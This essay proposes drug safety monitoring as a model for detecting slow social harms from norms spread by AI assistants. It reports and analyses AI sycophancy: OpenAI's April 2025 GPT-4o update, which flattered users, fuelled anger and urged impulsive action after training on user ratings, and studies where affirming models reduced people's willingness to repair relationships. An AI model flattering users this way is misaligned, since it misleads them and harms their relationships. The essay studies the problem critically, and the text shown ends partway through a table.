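# Drug safety monitoring as a model for detecting delayed harms of norms adopted through AI

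## What drug safety monitoring is and how it might apply to AI norms

Drug safety monitoring, or pharmacovigilance, is the detection, assessment and prevention of harms from medicines, especially after they go on sale. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency run it with manufacturers, which most countries require to pass on the reports of suspected harm they receive. Approval means that the evidence is good enough to start selling a drug, but some of the drug's important effects emerge only later, when far more people take it, for longer and in worse health than the trial participants.

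AI systems now convey rules of conduct to very large numbers of people, and those rules, like drugs, may have effects that nobody could see at release. The kind of monitoring used for drugs might also detect slow social effects, such as changes in how people treat their families or how institutions make decisions.

### From approval to withdrawal

The simplest reason a drug can pass its trials and still cause harm is that the trials may include too few people to reveal a rare side effect. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. If its trials give it to 3,000 people, the chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 26%. To have a 95% chance, the company needs about 3/p patients, where p is the risk per patient, or 30,000 here. One case would prove little, because people also get liver failure without the drug.

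Trial participants also differ from later patients. Companies often exclude pregnant women, very old people and people with several illnesses, and doctors then prescribe the drug to some of them anyway. Bigger trials with broader recruitment would ease both problems, but they would still miss harms that appear after the trial ends. Exposure is contact with the drug, including how much and for how long. A delayed harm becomes visible months or years after the exposure that caused it, and the time between the two is called latency. A six-month trial cannot show a harm with a latency of five years, however many people enrol.

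Monitoring after approval follows a rough sequence. First, a patient falls ill while taking a drug. This is called an adverse event, whether or not the drug caused it. If the patient or a doctor suspects that it did, either may send the regulator or the manufacturer an unsolicited report, known as a spontaneous report. A valid report needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a named drug and an event. Staff then code the description in a standard vocabulary, so that different descriptions of a headache are recorded under the same term.

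Analysts search the accumulated reports for signals. A signal is information suggesting a new or changed link between an exposure and a harm that deserves investigation, but it does not prove cause. Investigators go back to the cases and ask, for example, whether the symptom went away when the patient stopped the drug and returned when they resumed it. They also try to estimate how often the event occurs among people who take the drug and among people who do not, which requires a denominator, the number of people exposed. If the evidence supports the link, the regulator can change the label, restrict who may take the drug, order another study or, in the most extreme case, take the drug off the market.

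Much of this system dates from the thalidomide disaster. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for nausea in early pregnancy. In late 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, and William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, independently connected the drug with severe limb defects in newborns, and the German and British manufacturers withdrew it within weeks. By then it had injured an estimated 10,000 children. Individual doctors had seen cases earlier, but few had anywhere to report their suspicions for comparison with those of other doctors. Britain set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs in 1963, and in 1964 the committee began the Yellow Card scheme, named after the card doctors used to report suspected reactions. In 1968 the World Health Organization started an international monitoring programme that pooled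 reports from ten countries, so that reactions too rare to notice in one country's reports might be detected.

### Norms that spread through AI systems

An adopted AI norm is either a value or rule of conduct built into a widely used AI system, or a policy that people adopt on such a system's advice. The two cases differ enough to consider separately.

The clearest examples of the built-in kind are in the documents that AI developers publish about how their models should behave. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that much of the document consists of defaults, which describe what the model should do when neither the user nor the application's developer has expressed a preference. The model may adjust some defaults, such as tone, from context alone. Others, such as truthfulness and objectivity, should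 change only in response to an explicit instruction. The defaults include avoiding sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. A user who gives no instruction about this gets the default, much as a patient gets the standard tablet.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* serves the same purpose for the Claude models, and the company uses it in training them. It also opposes sycophancy and encouraging people to rely on Claude when this is not in their genuine interest. Businesses that build products on Claude can change many of its defaults within Anthropic's limits, so two people who both use Claude may be exposed to different norms.

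Both companies revise these documents. OpenAI issued the first Model Spec in 2024. Its *Model Release Notes* record updates on 12 September, 27 October and 18 December 2025 and on 18 August 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced another on 29 October 2026. Some of the changes are substantial. The October 2025 update added a section against language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Neither users nor developers can override this section, and its worked examples include relationship advice. The overview in that version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), included protecting OpenAI's licence to operate among the company's goals. The newest version groups its guidance under five values, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation,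 honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Users may still explicitly ask for a one-sided perspective, but the model should not assume they want one because it guesses they would like to hear it, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026).

How much this rewriting changes is open to dispute. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. His main criticism was that many of the new examples have easy answers and so give little guidance in hard cases. He also disliked several individual changes, including one to the values. OpenAI had cut back its sections on loving humanity and being curious and described this as deleting style guidance, but he thought these were never matters of style. If a developer can drop a value in what it describes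 as a style edit, a monitor needs every dated version of the text and cannot rely on the developer's summary of what changed.

Anthropic's document has a shorter public history. The current text, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), came out on 21 January 2026 and replaced an earlier constitution that was a list of standalone principles. Anthropic said at the time that it expected to make mistakes and hoped to correct them. The constitution goes further, saying that parts of the company's present thinking will probably "later look misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong in retrospect".

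The norms people encounter in a model's behaviour also differ somewhat from the written ones. When OpenAI tested its models on scenarios drawn from the whole Model Spec, compliance ranged from 72% for the 2024 model GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, with the later GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87%. These figures are averages over every kind of behaviour, so they do not measure how often a given model flatters a given user. Outsiders also have trouble finding this out. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes significant gaps in the available evidence, some of which comes from OpenAI's own account of how GPT-4o became sycophantic. The equivalent in pharmacy would be a batch whose contents differ from the label. A monitor has to consider the actual contents, so a norm counts as built in whether or not anyone intended it.

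The other kind of adopted norm exists outside the model. Suppose the head of a school asks an AI system how to deal with lateness and makes the answer a rule. Teachers then enforce the rule, parents get used to it, and the developer cannot undo it by retraining the model. Other schools may well have asked the same system the same question and received similar advice. To identify those schools later, a researcher would need records of where each policy came from, and schools have little reason to keep them.

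An assistant that affirms the user's side of a personal conflict by default is an example of a built-in norm, and it will be used throughout. Suppose a man describes a quarrel with his sister over the care of their father. The assistant, which has only his account, replies that his anger makes sense and that his sister has been unfair, and he goes to bed feeling better. Researchers have proposed reporting systems for AI harms, but he would have nothing to report that evening because nothing in the conversation looks like a harm.

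The worry is that if he and many other people bring their quarrels to such an assistant for two or three years, they might apologise less or give up on friendships sooner. This might not happen, and some users who blame themselves too readily could benefit from a little affirmation. OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to do the opposite of what this assistant does, so the example illustrates a default that training could produce, not either company's policy.

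The table below sets the main terms of drug monitoring beside their counterparts for a norm.

| Drug monitoring | Counterpart for an adopted AI norm | In the running example | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | A dated version of the norm, as the model or institution actually follows it | The default of affirming the user's side | Fairly close |
| Dose | How often, how strongly and for how long a person meets the norm | The number of quarrels the user describes, and how firmly the assistant takes his side | Doubtful |
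| Patient | The user, and anyone else whom the norm affects | The man and his sister | Doubtful |
| Adverse event | A harmful change in a person's life, a relationship or an institution | An estrangement | Doubtful |
| Unexposed group | People who do not use the system, or whose version lacks the norm | People who take their quarrels to a friend, or to a different assistant | Doubtful |
| Withdrawal | A new version of the model, or the repeal of the policy | An update after which the assistant asks how the sister sees it | Close for defaults, doubtful for policies |

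### Why delay matters

The case for monitoring norms after their release is connected to an older question about how an advanced AI should get its values. One answer is that the AI should compute what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better, and then put the result into effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", from 2004, is the best-known proposal of this kind. The alternative is for people to continue ordinary moral reflection and adopt its conclusions one law or default at a time, while they see how each one turns out.

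One argument for adopting values step by step is that people can find and reverse mistakes. Moral reflection may go wrong, and so may an AI's computation of where reflection would end. If an AI installs a complete set of values at once and the set contains an error, perhaps nobody will be left in a position to correct it. People who adopt one conclusion at a time can live with each for a while and abandon it if it seems wrong.

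Both developers lean this way. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the new Model Spec, OpenAI warns against a model that privately settles what someone "really" wants, or "what future society should choose". The model may point out that a user might come to regret an angry email, but it should not treat that forecast as a decision the user has already made. Anthropic gives human oversight priority over Claude's own ethical judgment for now, reasoning that training is imperfect and a model could turn out to have harmful values. Oversight should let people find and correct such faults before they "proliferate or have a negative impact on the world".

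The word "before" carries a good deal of weight there. A delayed harm, by definition, becomes visible only after the exposure. So the argument from error correction needs more than the power to reverse a norm. The mistake must have some effect that people can observe, somebody must trace the effect to the norm, and this must happen while reversal is still possible and still does some good. (People must also still regard the effect as bad, which a norm that alters their standard of harm could prevent.)

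Let L be the latency of the harm, D the time from its first appearance to a correction, and R the average interval between revisions of the norms. By the time the mistake is corrected, the developer will have made about (L + D)/R further revisions. The five updates of the Model Spec between September 2025 and October 2026 came on average 3.4 months apart. At that rate, if the harm takes two years to appear and another year to link to the norm and correct, there will be about ten later versions. Some may build on the mistaken one, and an investigator might blame any of them instead. If N new people meet the norm each month, about N × (L + D) of them will have done so before the correction. Harm will continue to appear after the correction, because people exposed in the last month may take another two years to show it.

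The usual ways of updating a behaviour document do not make up for this. OpenAI names the inputs that drive most changes to the Model Spec: public feedback, problems that staff notice in development and testing, changes in the company's other policies, and new products and capabilities. These may work well for a fault that annoys people within a week. The man who quarrelled with his sister was not annoyed. If the two have stopped speaking three years later, he is unlikely to file a complaint about a chatbot, and his sister, who never used it, even less so. (That one person's exposure can affect others in this way is what statisticians call interference.)

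A defender of the step-by-step approach could reply that late feedback is still better than none. This seems right, since a community that discovers its error after three years and ten revisions is better off than one that has locked the error in. But this claim is weaker than the one the argument began with, and it holds only where the damage can still be undone. The defender could also propose waiting L + D between steps. In the example, that means three years for each change, during which people go without any benefit the next change would have brought. By comparison, OpenAI says it usually writes the Model Spec no more than about three months ahead of its models' current behavior.

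Better monitoring can shorten D, but it can't do anything about L unless an early, measurable change, such as a drop in people's willingness to apologise after talking to the assistant, turns out to predict the later harm.

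## Experiments before and during release

Drug trials often rely on early measurements that stand in for a later outcome, because most trials end before that outcome could appear. AI developers also run experiments before they release a model, but these are usually shorter, and their usefulness depends heavily on what the developers measure.

### What a drug trial can rule out

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials before approval, and some go through a fourth afterwards. The table gives typical figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

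| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Finding a safe dose |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Early evidence of benefit, and common side effects |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Benefit compared with a placebo or another treatment, and less common side effects |
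| 4 | Several thousand patients | Varies | Safety and benefit after approval |

Patients join a trial at different times, so researchers follow each of them for less than the trial's full length. Most trials that drug approval depends on enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors.

Suppose n people take a drug in a trial and none of them has liver failure. If each person's risk is p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)^n. The highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

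(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 participants, the limit is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, a trial of that size would find at least one case more than 95% of the time.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If OpenAI had tested a model on 3,000 of them and found no cases of some harm, the harm could still have affected as many as 1 in 1,000 weekly users, or 500,000 people. The rule also applies only to events that rarely happen otherwise. Siblings often fall out without AI being involved, so a test for estrangement needs a comparison group and, for a slow harm, a much larger sample.

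The calculation is valid only if the participants resemble the people who will use the drug later. Suppose a trial excludes people with kidney disease, who make up a fifth of later patients. Their risk is 1 in 100, and everyone else's is 1 in 10,000. A trial of 3,000 people without kidney disease will probably see no cases, and the rule of three then gives a limit of 1 in 1,000. But the rate among actual patients is about 1 in 480, roughly twice that limit, because of the exclusion rather than chance.

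Short follow-up is harder to fix by recruiting more people, so researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome they care about, as cholesterol does for heart attacks. A surrogate can mislead even if it predicts the outcome well in people who take no drug. In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so they prescribed encainide and flecainide to suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that the drugs increased deaths in patients whose extra beats, the surrogate, they had already suppressed. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo.

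*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) measured how often safety problems emerge after approval. The study covered all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and tracked safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US label) and FDA safety communications until February 2017. Of these medicines, 71 (32%) had at least one such event, and the median time from approval to the first was 4.2 years. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, so in most cases the FDA thought the drug still worth having. Psychiatric drugs had nearly four times the event rate of other drugs. This may be relevant to products that act on mood and relationships, though the figures do not explain the difference.

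The 4.2 years include the time it took for enough people to take the drug, for the harm to appear, and for somebody to link the harm to the drug and persuade the FDA to act, so they are not a latency in the sense of the previous section. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an earlier study in which only half of new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction. None of these figures includes harms that nobody has yet linked to a drug.

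### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Most of the details come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which is fairly frank, though the company has an interest in how its own mistake is described.

OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, the company scores them with a set of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The April update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased sycophancy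 further because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI then put the update through its usual checks. Staff ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and safety evaluations, which tested mostly for direct harms by malicious users. Experienced model designers also spent time talking to the model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users to compare their ratings and usage with those of other users.

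The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while and its Model Spec already discouraged it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the good test results and decided to release the new version.

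The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and users' feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

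This was extremely fast by the standards of drug safety. OpenAI could act quickly because users could see the fault in the replies themselves, without waiting for harm to follow. A milder version of the same tendency, such as the assistant that sides with the man against his sister, might have passed the same checks and stayed in use.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its pre-release evaluations. It also promised to block a release based on testers' judgment, even when the A/B results look good. It is hard to tell how useful this second change is, because testers may often feel that an update is slightly off when it later turns out to be harmless, and OpenAI does not report how often that happens.

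The users' ratings were a surrogate endpoint here for whether the model helped people. They are a reasonable surrogate for many faults, since someone who asks for a working program and gets a broken one will probably give it a thumbs-down. But flattery raises the rating directly, whether or not the advice helps, much as the heart drugs suppressed extra beats without keeping patients alive. Training on the ratings made the problem worse, as if a drug company had chosen a compound for how well it suppressed extra beats and then cited that suppression as evidence that the compound was safe.

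In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help only if people got tired of the flattery.

### Randomised studies of AI use

Academic researchers have begun to measure outcomes other than ratings. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common sycophancy is. They gave 11 AI models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. The models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average. This suggests that AI models normally affirm users a good deal, and that the April update stood out mainly because it went much further.

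They then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read either a reply that took their side or one that agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI model in an eight-turn chat. Those whose model took their side were 1.03 points more convinced that they were right, on a seven-point scale, than those with a less sycophantic model. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, a reduction of about 10%. In the two experiments with imagined conflicts, this willingness was 28% and 21% lower. Telling participants that the reply came from a person rather than an AI made no significant difference.

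In a 2025 preprint of the same work, Cheng and colleagues also reported that participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. An A/B test on these participants would have favoured the version that made them less inclined to apologise.

The size of the effect depends on what the sycophantic model is compared with. In the imagined conflicts, the other reply told people that they had behaved badly, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) instead used a neutral model that set out several perspectives without taking a side. In one of its experiments, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic model did not make participants blame the other person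 more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured different things, so both results can be right. Still, a developer who replaced an affirming assistant with a neutral one should probably expect a smaller improvement than the Cheng figures suggest.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran the study closest to the running example. For three weeks, 1,364 people in the United States either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or used no model. By the end, people with the sycophantic model were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to close friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral model (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

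That difference is 0.20 standard deviations, which is small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, though registered in advance, so the result needs repeating. The time that people spent with others did not change. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people had begun to compare their friends with the AI. Participants in the neutral group felt better understood by people than by the model, by 0.56 points, and with the sycophantic model the gap shrank to 0.13. This narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. But the researchers did not control how understood each person felt, so the explanation is less secure than the effect itself.

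Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the dose of relationship-seeking behaviour in an AI model. They found a direction in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. Adding it makes the model warmer and more personal, and subtracting it makes the model colder and more formal. They made five versions of the model, with strengths from −1 to +1, and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of them for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

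At the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth the advantage had fallen to 4 points. Meanwhile people's sadness at the end of their conversations grew from week to week, and it grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. A month with these versions made no discernible difference to emotional or social health compared with the colder ones. Kirk and colleagues borrowed a measure from medicine, the number needed to harm, which is how many people must have an exposure for one more of them to suffer a harm. They estimated it at 23 for a pattern of wanting the AI more while liking it less. (The harm here is a pattern in questionnaire answers, which is a long way from a diagnosis.)

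Attachment peaked at a strength of about +0.5 and was lower at +1, perhaps because people found the most effusive version off-putting. The median model released in 2025 was equivalent to +0.28. A curve of this shape would make a norm's harms harder to monitor. Drug investigators treat a harm that rises with the dose as evidence that the drug causes it, but here a comparison of moderate and extreme versions could make the stronger dose look safer.

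Some differences between chatbots may not matter much. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) gave 981 people a chatbot for four weeks and randomly varied its mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and the kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Their abstract reports no significant effect of either on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Their March 2025 version had reported somewhat better outcomes with voice than with text, so the result seems to depend on the analysis.

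People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever version they had. This may be because lonely people talk to chatbots more, which would be an example of confounding, where a difference between groups can be mistaken for an effect of the exposure. Every participant had a chatbot, so the study cannot show whether having one made people better or worse off.

### What a few weeks leave unknown

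The longest of these randomised studies lasted four weeks, while the harm in the running example might take two or three years. Kirk and colleagues found that four weeks of conversations with a relationship-seeking version of the AI raised people's wish for AI companionship in future by nearly 6 points out of 100. They also ran a parallel trial in which 1,506 people talked to the AI once and answered questions a month later. A single conversation with the relationship-seeking version had no detectable effect on that wish. A one-session test would therefore have missed the effect, and nobody knows what a four-week test misses.

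Researchers also cannot simply extend the trend. If the 0.19-point difference in social satisfaction kept growing at the rate of its first three weeks, it would reach about 6.6 points after two years, on a scale with a range of only 6. The growth must therefore slow or reverse at some point, and three weeks of data cannot show when. People might get bored with flattery, as they did with the warmer models in the Kirk study. They might also settle into a slightly lower opinion of their friends, or begin to see less of them.

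Many of the outcomes are also intentions or feelings. A person who feels less like apologising to his sister this evening may apologise next week because their mother tells him to. But people do seem to act on what AI systems tell them. *Tailored to you* (2026), a longitudinal study of personalised models, cites earlier work in which participants reported following an AI's advice about health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. The studies described here did not ask the friends and relatives affected, or test what happens when a school or an employer makes an AI's advice into a rule.

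Longer studies are possible, but they lose participants. In the Kirk trial, 89% of participants completed the four weeks. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports on two surveys, about a year apart, of users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters. Of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey, 439 answered the second. Those who kept up their AI companionship tended to report lower well-being, which the researchers connect with less human interaction, but nobody had assigned them to use the service.

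The researchers adjusted statistically for the missing people, which requires assumptions about why they left. Without such assumptions, if 44 of the 439 had reported some harm, the share harmed among all 1,182 could be anywhere from 4% (none of the missing people harmed) to 67% (all of them harmed).

Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, compare short experiments on AI to studying diet by measuring a single meal in a laboratory. They also point out that newer models have overtaken those used in the most rigorous studies. Longer trials make this problem worse. If a researcher freezes one model for three years, the result may describe a product that nobody uses any more, and if the model changes during the trial, it is unclear which version the result is about. It would also be hard to justify ethically assigning people to an assistant for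 years if the researcher seriously suspects that it damages families. A developer could instead introduce a new default to some users before others, and researchers could compare the groups before everyone has it.

### The debate over drug-style approval

OpenAI built the April update, chose the tests, interpreted the results and decided to release it. A drug company can't do all of this, because a regulator decides whether a drug can be sold. Some people have therefore proposed that governments approve the most capable AI models in a similar way, so that a developer could release a model only after giving an agency satisfactory evidence that it is safe.

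The findings on user preference strengthen the case. If people prefer a model that flatters them, a company that removes the flattery risks losing customers to one that does not, and a rule that binds every company would remove that worry. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that governments should seriously consider approval regulation, but lists preparations they should pursue before applying it to any frontier model. It also notes that the FDA had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. I think those devices are probably easier to regulate than a general assistant, because software that reads heart scans has one purpose, so the regulator knows what to test, while people use an assistant for both tax forms and family quarrels.

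Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell were more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), arguing that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly. The product is hard to define, and nobody can yet list its harms well enough to assign them probabilities. The risks may also spread beyond users, and many different companies are involved in building and deploying a model. But Carpenter and Ezell thought that better testing methods and experience with other kinds of regulation could make approval more workable.

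The April episode shows why it is hard to define the product. OpenAI changed the model's behaviour late on a Sunday night by editing its instructions. If every change had needed approval, the company would have had to leave the flattering version in place while it waited. Drug law handles a similar problem by letting companies strengthen a warning before the FDA has reviewed the new wording. An AI regulator could likewise let developers return to an approved version at once. It would still have to decide which of the many smaller changes, by the developer and by businesses that build on the model, create a new product.

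Requiring approval would not have stopped the April update either, unless the regulator had asked for the right evidence. An agency that accepted user ratings as its endpoint would have seen the same good results as OpenAI and might well have made the same decision.

Since 2024, some researchers who study these effects have called for outside control without settling on a licence. Cheng and colleagues see a need for "external regulatory or accountability mechanisms". Parikh and colleagues put more emphasis on studying whole populations and on using changes in the models and the law as natural experiments.

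Drug regulators already compromise between early release and full evidence. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and the company must then confirm the benefit in further trials. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, most often by adding a new warning, and the median time to the first action was 2.2 years. Two drugs left the market for safety reasons. Patients with advanced cancer may reasonably accept these risks for the chance of a longer life, but it is less obvious that someone who wants advice from an AI about a quarrel would reasonably accept similar ones.

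A similar rule for AI could require a developer to compare a new default with a neutral one for three weeks before release, and to ask people about their relationships as well as whether they liked the answers. A three-week trial would probably be feasible, since OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. A two-year trial would not fit that schedule, so evidence about slower harms would have to come from people already using the model.

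## Voluntary reports of harm

The cheapest way to learn about harms among people who already use a product is to let them, or the professionals who look after them, report those harms. Drug regulators rely on these spontaneous reports, and several groups of researchers now want something similar for AI. The method has caught rare and dramatic harms that trials missed. It is much worse at detecting harms that develop slowly or look like ordinary misfortune, and the quarrel between the man and his sister could easily lead to a harm of that kind.

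### The path of one report

Suppose a woman in Ohio starts a new antibiotic, her skin turns yellow three weeks later, and her pharmacist suspects the drug. US law does not require the woman, her pharmacist or her doctor to report the reaction, but any of them may report it to the manufacturer or to the FDA through its MedWatch programme. If the manufacturer receives a report, it must send it to the FDA within 15 calendar days if the reaction is serious and not mentioned on the label. "Serious" legally means, roughly, that the patient died or nearly died, was hospitalised, suffered a lasting disability or had a child with a birth defect. Some other countries also require health professionals to report.

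A report needs only a patient, a reporter, a drug and an event to be valid and enter the system, but judging it takes more information. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, describe a fuller report that includes the dose and batch number, the dates of treatment and the reason for it, any other medicines, how the doctor confirmed and treated the reaction, and how it turned out. The dates show that the woman's jaundice began three weeks after her first dose. The list of other medicines shows whether she was also taking a lot of paracetamol, which can damage the liver.

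The FDA keeps the report in its Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) and sends a copy to VigiBase, the global database of the WHO's monitoring programme, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden maintains. European reports reach VigiBase through EudraVigilance, the European Medicines Agency's database. FAERS and VigiBase each hold tens of millions of reports, so an analyst in Uppsala may find similar cases from several countries even if no doctor has seen more than one.

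An assessor must then judge whether the antibiotic caused the jaundice. Many use six categories from the WHO programme. "Certain" requires plausible timing, no other disease or drug that could explain the event, improvement after the patient stops the drug and, if necessary, a recurrence when she takes it again. "Probable" does not require a recurrence. "Possible" means the timing fits but something else could explain the event, and "unlikely" means the timing makes a link improbable. The last two categories are for reports with too little information. A sensible doctor would not give the woman the antibiotic again just to find out more, so if she recovers after stopping it and tests negative for hepatitis, her case is classed as probable.

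Suppose the man and his sister stop speaking two years after he begins using the assistant, and in the meantime their father has died and they have argued about the house. On this scale, an assessor could hardly rate the assistant's role in the estrangement higher than "possible". Seeing what happens when he stops using the assistant would not help much either, because if the assistant did contribute to the loss of his sister's trust, closing his account would not restore it. The categories suit reactions that begin soon after the exposure and fade soon after it ends.

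### How much goes unreported

Measuring under-reporting requires a more complete count to compare with the official one. For example, a researcher might identify drug reactions from every patient record in a hospital and check how many the national system received. Hazell and Shakir, in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), reviewed 37 studies of this general kind from 12 countries. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%.

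Doctors often failed to report even serious reactions. In five studies of general practice, a median of 80% of the more serious reactions went unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In five hospital studies, the median for the more serious reactions was 95%. In studies of a specific severe reaction to a specific drug, it was 85%.

Toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction about as hard to overlook as any, causes large areas of skin to die and peel away. It is usually caused by a drug, and about one person in a million develops it each year. For *Evaluation of the Extent of Under-Reporting of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions*, Mittmann, Knowles and colleagues searched for every Canadian case from 1995 to 2000. The national monitoring programme had received 25 reports, while hospital discharge records pointed to 674 cases, which puts the share reported at 4%.

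The 674 is an estimate, because the hospitals' diagnosis code also covered other conditions and the researchers attributed 15.5% of the 4,349 admissions under it to this one. They also asked 22 burn centres for their case counts. Fourteen gave a combined total of 250 cases, which put the share reported at 10%. The true share was probably lower, since the other centres may also have treated patients.

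Reporting rates are sometimes much higher than this. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites Australian rates of 71.6% for 81 patients with severe skin reactions at one centre and 47.5% for 80 patients with anaphylaxis. The variation is arguably a bigger problem than the low median, because a regulator who has only the reports cannot tell how many cases there were. If doctors report a share r of all cases, k reports mean k/r cases. Six reports would mean 100 cases if r is 6%, but 33 if r is 18% and 300 if r is 2%.

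A few reports can still be enough to reveal a harm that is very rare in people who have not taken the drug. If a new drug causes 100 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis and doctors report four, the regulator will probably notice, because almost nothing else causes it. Family estrangement, by contrast, has many causes. Suppose 10 million people a year discuss a family quarrel with the affirming assistant, and it raises the share who become estranged from a relative that year from 1% to 1.1%. That makes 10,000 extra estrangements. If one estranged user in 1,000 sends a report, the developer gets 110 reports instead of 100. Chance alone moves such a count by about 10 from year to year (the square root of 100), so the developer could not recognise the excess even if it knew the normal figure, which it has no way of knowing.

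### Why people do not report

In 1976 the drug safety researcher Inman listed the reasons doctors fail to report adverse drug reactions. These became known as his "seven deadly sins", and later writers have added to them. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) sorted the findings of 65 studies under these headings. The table gives five of the main reasons, with a guess at the form each might take for someone who uses an AI assistant.

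| Reason | For a health professional | Share of studies that mention it | Average share of respondents who gave it | For an AI user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Not recognising a reaction, or not knowing what to report and how | 86% | 38% | Not knowing that advice about a quarrel could count as a harm |
| Lethargy | Lack of time or interest, putting it off | 85% | 33% | Not bothering once the conversation is over |
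| Complacency | Believing that drugs on sale are safe and their serious reactions already known | 46% | 29% | Assuming that the developer has tested for this |
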